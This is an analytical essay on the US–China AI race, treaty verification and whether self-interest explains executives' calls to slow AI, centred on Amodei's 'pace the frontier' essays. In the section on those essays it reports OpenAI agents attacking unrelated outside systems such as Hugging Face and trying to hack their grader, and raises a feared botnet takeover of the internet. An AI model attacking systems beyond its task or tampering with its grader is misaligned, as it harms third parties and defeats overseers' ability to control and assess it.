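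Verification of an AI treaty can be imperfect, as long as it catches cheating before the cheater gains a decisive advantage. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran worked on this principle. It was meant to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb, so that other governments would have time to notice and respond. Suppose inspectors would take three months to discover a secret training run. An AI agreement could hold if a country needed a year of cheating to gain a decisive advantage, but it would probably collapse if the country needed only a month, as people who expect an extremely fast intelligence explosion might believe. People who think an AI treaty is impossible should therefore say how quickly they expect a secret lead to become decisive. For the same reason, an agreement would be easier to keep if the two countries made it before AI research speeds up much further.

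The Cold War gives mixed evidence on whether negotiating from strength works. In 1983 the US began to put new medium-range missiles in Western Europe, and the Soviet Union walked out of arms talks. Four years later the two countries signed a treaty that abolished all their ground-launched missiles of that type and allowed inspectors on each other's bases. Supporters of negotiating from strength can reasonably cite the treaty as a success, though Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power helped a great deal.

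The American position was far stronger in 1946, when no other country had the atomic bomb. The US offered to put nuclear technology under international control, but it would have kept its own bombs until inspections were working. The Soviet Union refused to give up its programme on those terms and tested a bomb three years later. The two sides were roughly equal when they signed the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. A large lead can make the weaker side suspicious and the stronger side complacent. Trump's remark that leaders "don't open it up" is a fair example of that complacency.

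Bessent gave a more practical reason for keeping the lead, saying American laboratories needed it as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He may well be right, and his argument doesn't conflict with most of what the critics want. Sharing a method for testing whether a model can escape human control gives away very little of the lead, though sharing a test for hacking ability gives away more, because a rival could learn from it which skills to train. Negotiators will have to judge such cases one at a time, which would be easier if a senator could hold a panel with Chinese scientists without being accused of helping the other side.

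## Does self-interest explain who says what about the race?

When a chip maker says that America should sell more chips abroad, or the head of a leading AI company says that everyone should slow down, people ask what the speaker stands to gain. The answer affects how much to trust the speaker, but it can't show that the speaker is wrong.

An example with invented numbers shows how much a speaker's self-interest can weaken a warning as evidence. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that China is about to overtake the US in AI, and then a defence contractor warns that it is. Because alarm helps sell the contractor's products, he would give this warning 95% of the time if it were true and 90% of the time if it were false. In 200 such situations, with China about to overtake the US in half of them, the listener would hear 95 true warnings and 90 false ones. Hearing the warning should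 therefore raise the listener's estimate only from 50% to about 51%.

| Speaker | Warns if the danger is real | Warns if it isn't | Chance of danger after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor who profits from alarm | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| Analyst with nothing at stake | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Company that would lose sales by warning | 40% | 2% | 95% |

The contractor's warning is nearly worthless as evidence, so a listener who hears it still puts the chance of danger at about 50%. A critic who concludes that China is no threat because Palantir profits from saying otherwise has treated weak evidence for a threat as evidence against one. The contractor's silence would be more informative, because he would stay silent 5% of the time if the danger were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. Silence would lower the chance of danger to about 33%.

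These numbers matter only when the listener has to take the speaker's word for a claim. Aschenbrenner runs a fund that profits from AI spending, but anyone can check his arithmetic about the Gulf War without knowing about the fund.

It is hard to estimate how often a speaker would raise the alarm if nothing were wrong, because nobody can observe that directly. The best clues come from comparing speakers whose interests differ and from watching what people do when their stated beliefs cost them money.

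### Chip makers and chip buyers

The dispute over chip exports is the best case for explaining people's positions by their interests, because someone who knew only what each company sold could have guessed which policy it would favour. Nvidia and Anthropic both want America to win. Nvidia sells chips, and it says America "wins" by "sharing our technologies with the world", according to Transformer. Anthropic buys chips and sells models that compete with Chinese ones. Its head of national security policy, Tarun Chhabra, spoke for the company at a Senate committee in December 2025. He said access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap (Chhabra 2025).

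That guess works less well for other companies. A trade group representing Amazon, Meta and Microsoft opposed stricter controls, although all three have money in models that compete with Chinese ones. David Sacks argued for selling chips to China, yet Transformer lists him as an investor in Meta, Amazon and Elon Musk's xAI, which would all face weaker Chinese competition if the controls worked. It is easy to find other interests that would explain these positions, such as Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses abroad. But anyone who keeps adding interests until they fit can explain every position, so the explanation no longer predicts which position a company or person will take.

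Even when people's opinions match their interests, the opinions may have come first. Chhabra worked on the export controls in the White House before he joined Anthropic. People who already think advanced AI is decisive are more likely to work for a company that says so, and people who think open trade strengthens America may prefer to work at Nvidia.

### When a position costs money

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies anywhere that are majority-owned by firms based in China or other restricted countries. Chhabra told the senators that no other frontier developer had gone that far. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the change would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, when its sales were running at about $5 billion a year. If Anthropic had talked about China only to help its sales, it could have kept those customers and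 gone on saying the same things.

The ban also benefited Anthropic. It made copying Claude through foreign subsidiaries harder for Chinese firms, and it gave Chhabra something to cite when he asked the Senate for tighter controls. But the ban probably cost more than it earned, at least at first, so it is moderately good evidence that the company's leaders believe what they say about China, though not that they are right.

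### "We must pace the frontier"

In January 2026 Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI was "fundamentally untenable". On 12 September he published an essay asking for a slowdown. This change is a good test of whether self-interest explains his position, because critics can check whether the evidence or his interests changed in between.

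Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and tried to hack the program grading them. The incident did little damage, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He added that less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

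He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators the sort of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and Amodei asked governments to require it of the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Since competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking the law, he wanted a narrow waiver from antitrust rules.
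3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it would be to check compliance.

Amodei didn't want to halt training. He wrote that a pause had made little sense to him in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how a dangerous one might behave. Now, he wrote, an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

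He kept most of his earlier view of the race and still wanted to restrict China's access to chips, which is why Beijing read the essay as a plan for American hegemony. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes him as saying that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", and reports his condition that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects. That condition is hard to reconcile with the extra year or two. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had estimated the lead at several months or more, so American companies probably couldn't take a whole extra year unless China also slowed down or chip controls widened the gap. The plan therefore depends on chip controls, which are also the part that most obviously helps Anthropic against its Chinese competitors.

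Bauschard criticises the essay without guessing at anyone's motives. He asks which capabilities a Chinese lead would involve, how large it would have to be, and how a better model would lead to drones without the factories and minerals to make them. He also thinks Amodei contradicts himself by fearing that AI will escape human control while assuming that China's AI will obey its government. That seems unfair, since in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects would risk losing control of their AI, and that they would be a military danger if they kept control. But Bauschard's question about the size of the lead is a good one, and Amodei's shares in Anthropic make his answer no better or worse.

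### Who agreed, and who didn't

Sam Altman replied the same day, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," in a post quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). He also promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators on the same terms. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call too, and Musk and Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated agreement, according to Garekar.

In the same week that Trump answered that whoever wins AI wins, he also conceded to reporters at his golf resort in Ireland that "we can put guardrails" on AI, but blamed "negative forces" for raising things that wouldn't happen (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). The next day he telephoned Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles, and told the audience that the danger was a hoax. Huang had also dismissed AI risks as overblown. Nvidia sells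 chips to nearly everyone in the race and would probably lose orders if they all slowed down, so Huang's dismissal is about as informative as the contractor's alarm.

Sacks made the most detailed case that the call was selfish. He said it looked like regulatory capture, and that companies frightened by their unreleased models could slow down without anyone's permission. He also told them to stop pretending their motives were "purely altruistic", because they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack.

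The charge about liability is an odd reason to dismiss the warning, because a company expects large lawsuits only if it thinks its product may well do a lot of harm. If Amodei and Altman feared being sued over a cyberattack, they had a selfish motive, but they also believed in the danger.

Sacks has a better point about permission, since Anthropic had already held back Claude Mythos Preview without asking anyone. But a company that slowed all its research for a year while others carried on might lose its customers and most of its influence over its competitors, so it is reasonable for the company to want those competitors to slow down too.

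Trump and Sacks also disagreed about what regulation would do to these companies. Garekar quotes Trump asking when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Sacks thought regulation would protect them from newer rivals. Different rules could have different effects, but the same rule can't both ruin a company and protect it. If Trump was right, the companies were speaking against their own interests, which is normally a reason to take a warning more seriously.

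### Can a leader and a laggard both gain?

Some details of the plan support the suspicion that incumbents were protecting themselves. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, writes that the word "frontier" sounds like statesmanship and "functions like a moat". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, which was leading the industry and preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic already does much of the testing it wants the government to require, so a new rule would cost it less than it would cost its competitors.

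Companies that give their models away would probably suffer most from Amodei's plan. In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) thinks the plan requires an owner who can withdraw a model if something goes wrong, and nobody can withdraw a model that people have downloaded. Leavy wants the US to win the race and worries that the plan would leave the market for open models to China, whose Qwen models were downloaded three billion times in six months. American developers of open models would have the same complaint, and Anthropic sells only closed models.

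Karpf also doubts that the evaluators would be independent, since they would have desks at Anthropic and look at the same data as its staff. If they earned a fifth as much as the staff, they would eventually apply for jobs there, and if they earned the same, Anthropic's investors would have to fund their salaries. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at Enron, one of its biggest clients. Banks do have supervisors working inside them, but only because governments insist on it. This is a strong argument against relying on companies to volunteer access, but it is less fair to Amodei, who also asked governments to make the access compulsory.

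Two facts fit badly with the idea that Anthropic wanted regulation simply to make money. First, Anthropic had just seen how much government power over AI could harm it. Garekar recounts that in June 2026 the White House used export-control law to ban the company's most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because officials feared that users could get around the safeguards. Second, a limit on the pace of progress would restrict the fastest company most, at least if the government enforced it evenly.

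The theory explains Musk's position even less well, because his company was not the leader and a laggard has no reason to freeze the existing order. Someone could reply that Musk wanted time to catch up, which is believable because he signed the letter calling for a six-month pause in March 2023, the same month he incorporated xAI. But if a leader supports a slowdown to stay ahead and a laggard supports it to catch up, self-interest could explain support from any company, and opposition just as easily. A critic therefore has to look at which kind of slowdown each company asks for and how much it gives up before the others do.

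### Were they really afraid?

Employees of AI companies were voicing alarm well before the essay. In July, 1,134 employees of AI laboratories signed a letter asking the US government to build the means to pace development, according to Stanciuc. Many presumably held shares that could lose value in a slowdown. Days before Amodei published, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and said that people building these systems sincerely thought AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, agreed with him and put the chance above 10% within ten years. Trent, who reports both remarks, calls this sort of fear Anthropic's product. That might explain why the company would advertise such fears, but it is a strange reason for an employee to resign.

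The request for antitrust relief wasn't new either. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes Anthropic asking regulators, at least ten months before the essay, for guidance on what safety coordination the law allowed. The paper also quotes OpenAI's charter, which promises that the company will stop competing with a careful rival that comes close to building AGI first, and help it instead. OpenAI wrote that in 2018, before it had a chatbot business to protect, so the idea of stopping the competition came before the profits. The charter is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do now, though, because the company has never had to keep the promise.

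Karpf believes that Amodei means what he says but puts his commercial ambitions ahead of his concern, because he "is not worried enough to delay going public". Altman did better by that standard. On 29 September he said that OpenAI would postpone its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Yet Karpf trusts Altman much less than Amodei. OpenAI was also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time, so the delay may not have been much of a sacrifice. A single apparent sacrifice is hard to interpret without knowing what else the company has arranged.

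The heads of five companies also should not be counted as five independent witnesses. Three days after the essay, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. They may have persuaded each other with good evidence, but their agreement on 12 September was less spontaneous than it looked.

Both the evidence and Anthropic's interests had changed since January. Progress had accelerated and OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems, but Anthropic had also moved ahead of OpenAI and was about to sell shares. Sincere alarm seems to explain the timing and the breadth of support better than a plan to shut out rivals does, especially as employees had asked for something similar two months earlier. Self-interest explains more about the remedy. Amodei asked for a pace at which Anthropic could still succeed,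 while a frightened person without a company might have asked for a halt. The Chinese threat was one of his main reasons for not stopping. If self-interest has distorted his judgement, it may have affected his confidence that a careful company should keep building more than his fear of what could go wrong.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI business). They alleged that the companies had illegally agreed to slow improvements to their competing products, and asked for an injunction and triple damages. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the subscribers built their case almost entirely on executives' public statements. They claim that Amodei made an offer, Altman accepted it, and Lehane confirmed it. They cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that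 the companies knew they needed one, and Altman's remark that OpenAI wouldn't wait for an exemption as evidence of intent.

The subscribers suing the companies don't allege that the safety concerns are fake. They may not need to prove bad faith, because an agreement to slow AI could be illegal even if the companies were sincere. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that cheap work would endanger the public. The justices didn't ask whether the engineers were sincere, since they thought it was up to Congress to decide whether competition was too dangerous.

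The request for an antitrust exemption could also be honest and still harm customers. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it "a ruse", but their worry about powerful companies settling things among themselves doesn't depend on the companies being insincere. Competitors who meet to discuss safety can easily end up discussing prices or release dates, whatever they intended. That is a reason to have officials at these meetings and to publish what the companies agree.

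### What the companies did afterwards

On 29 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord on "Super Intelligence" at the White House. It calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", which in practice means voluntary. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, according to Basu. Huang also signed, although he thinks the dangers are overblown, so signing is weak evidence that someone believes in them.

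The same day, OpenAI launched a range of products meant to work more independently, including a personal assistant. During Altman's speech, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. Reuters had just described Anthropic's leaked prospectus, in which the company set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies have a legal reason to list every risk in a prospectus, so that warning is weaker evidence of fear than Coxon's resignation.

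None of this proves that the companies broke their word. Amodei had said that progress would still seem fast, so a company could keep releasing products whether or not it was pacing itself. Outsiders will struggle to tell which companies are pacing themselves unless the evaluators can publish what they find.

In November, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that embedded evaluators had started work at Anthropic. He proposed a law covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing more generally. He said that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily and had often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. He also repeated that a halt was neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states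 must not build advanced AI first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts rather than argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Anthropic's existence depends on that belief, so it deserves at least as much scrutiny as his warnings.

So Anthropic kept the one promise it made unconditionally. Keeping it was a small sacrifice compared with slowing its research, though it does give outsiders a chance to embarrass the company.

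### Do the critics have interests too?

Critics of the race narrative also have employers, donors and reputations. The foundation that funds Transformer worries about catastrophes caused by AI, so it would probably welcome an article about the dangers of racing. Transformer's editor also helped write the paper behind the article, and is therefore not the ideal person to check the article.

Other critics have institutional reasons for their views. Hanley has worked for the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies and could be expected to oppose almost any antitrust exemption, so his opposition to this one isn't very informative. Food & Water Watch wants to stop new data centres and would have reason to attack the race argument even if China were about to overtake the US. Karpf has dissected the manifestos of technology executives for years. Academics also benefit, because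 an article arguing that everyone in Washington has misunderstood China will attract more readers than one that agrees with the Pentagon.

Readers should discount these critics' conclusions as they would Nvidia's, and give more weight to statements that are inconvenient for the critics. Karpf's statement that Amodei is probably sincere carries more weight than his criticism, because a writer with his record had good reason to leave it out. Hanley and Rao think the exemption is a ruse, but they propose a structure for safety talks, which suggests that they don't regard the danger as invented. Abiri teaches at a Chinese state university, and Beijing is unlikely to object to his case for regulating American AI, but it probably would object to his support for stronger export controls against biological weapons.

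A foundation grant is tiny beside a $2 trillion valuation, and no critic of the race could gain as much as Nvidia would from open access to the Chinese market. But a journalist whose job depends on one foundation may feel more pressure than a billionaire who could retire tomorrow. Far less information is available about the critics' money than about the companies', so the lack of a known conflict doesn't show that the critics are disinterested.

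We learn as little from a critic who would deny that China was racing whatever China did as from a contractor who would always warn that it was. Some China specialists have shown that their views can change. Thompson reported that they had become less sure that Chinese laboratories weren't serious about AGI, even though this was inconvenient for anyone who had publicly dismissed the idea.
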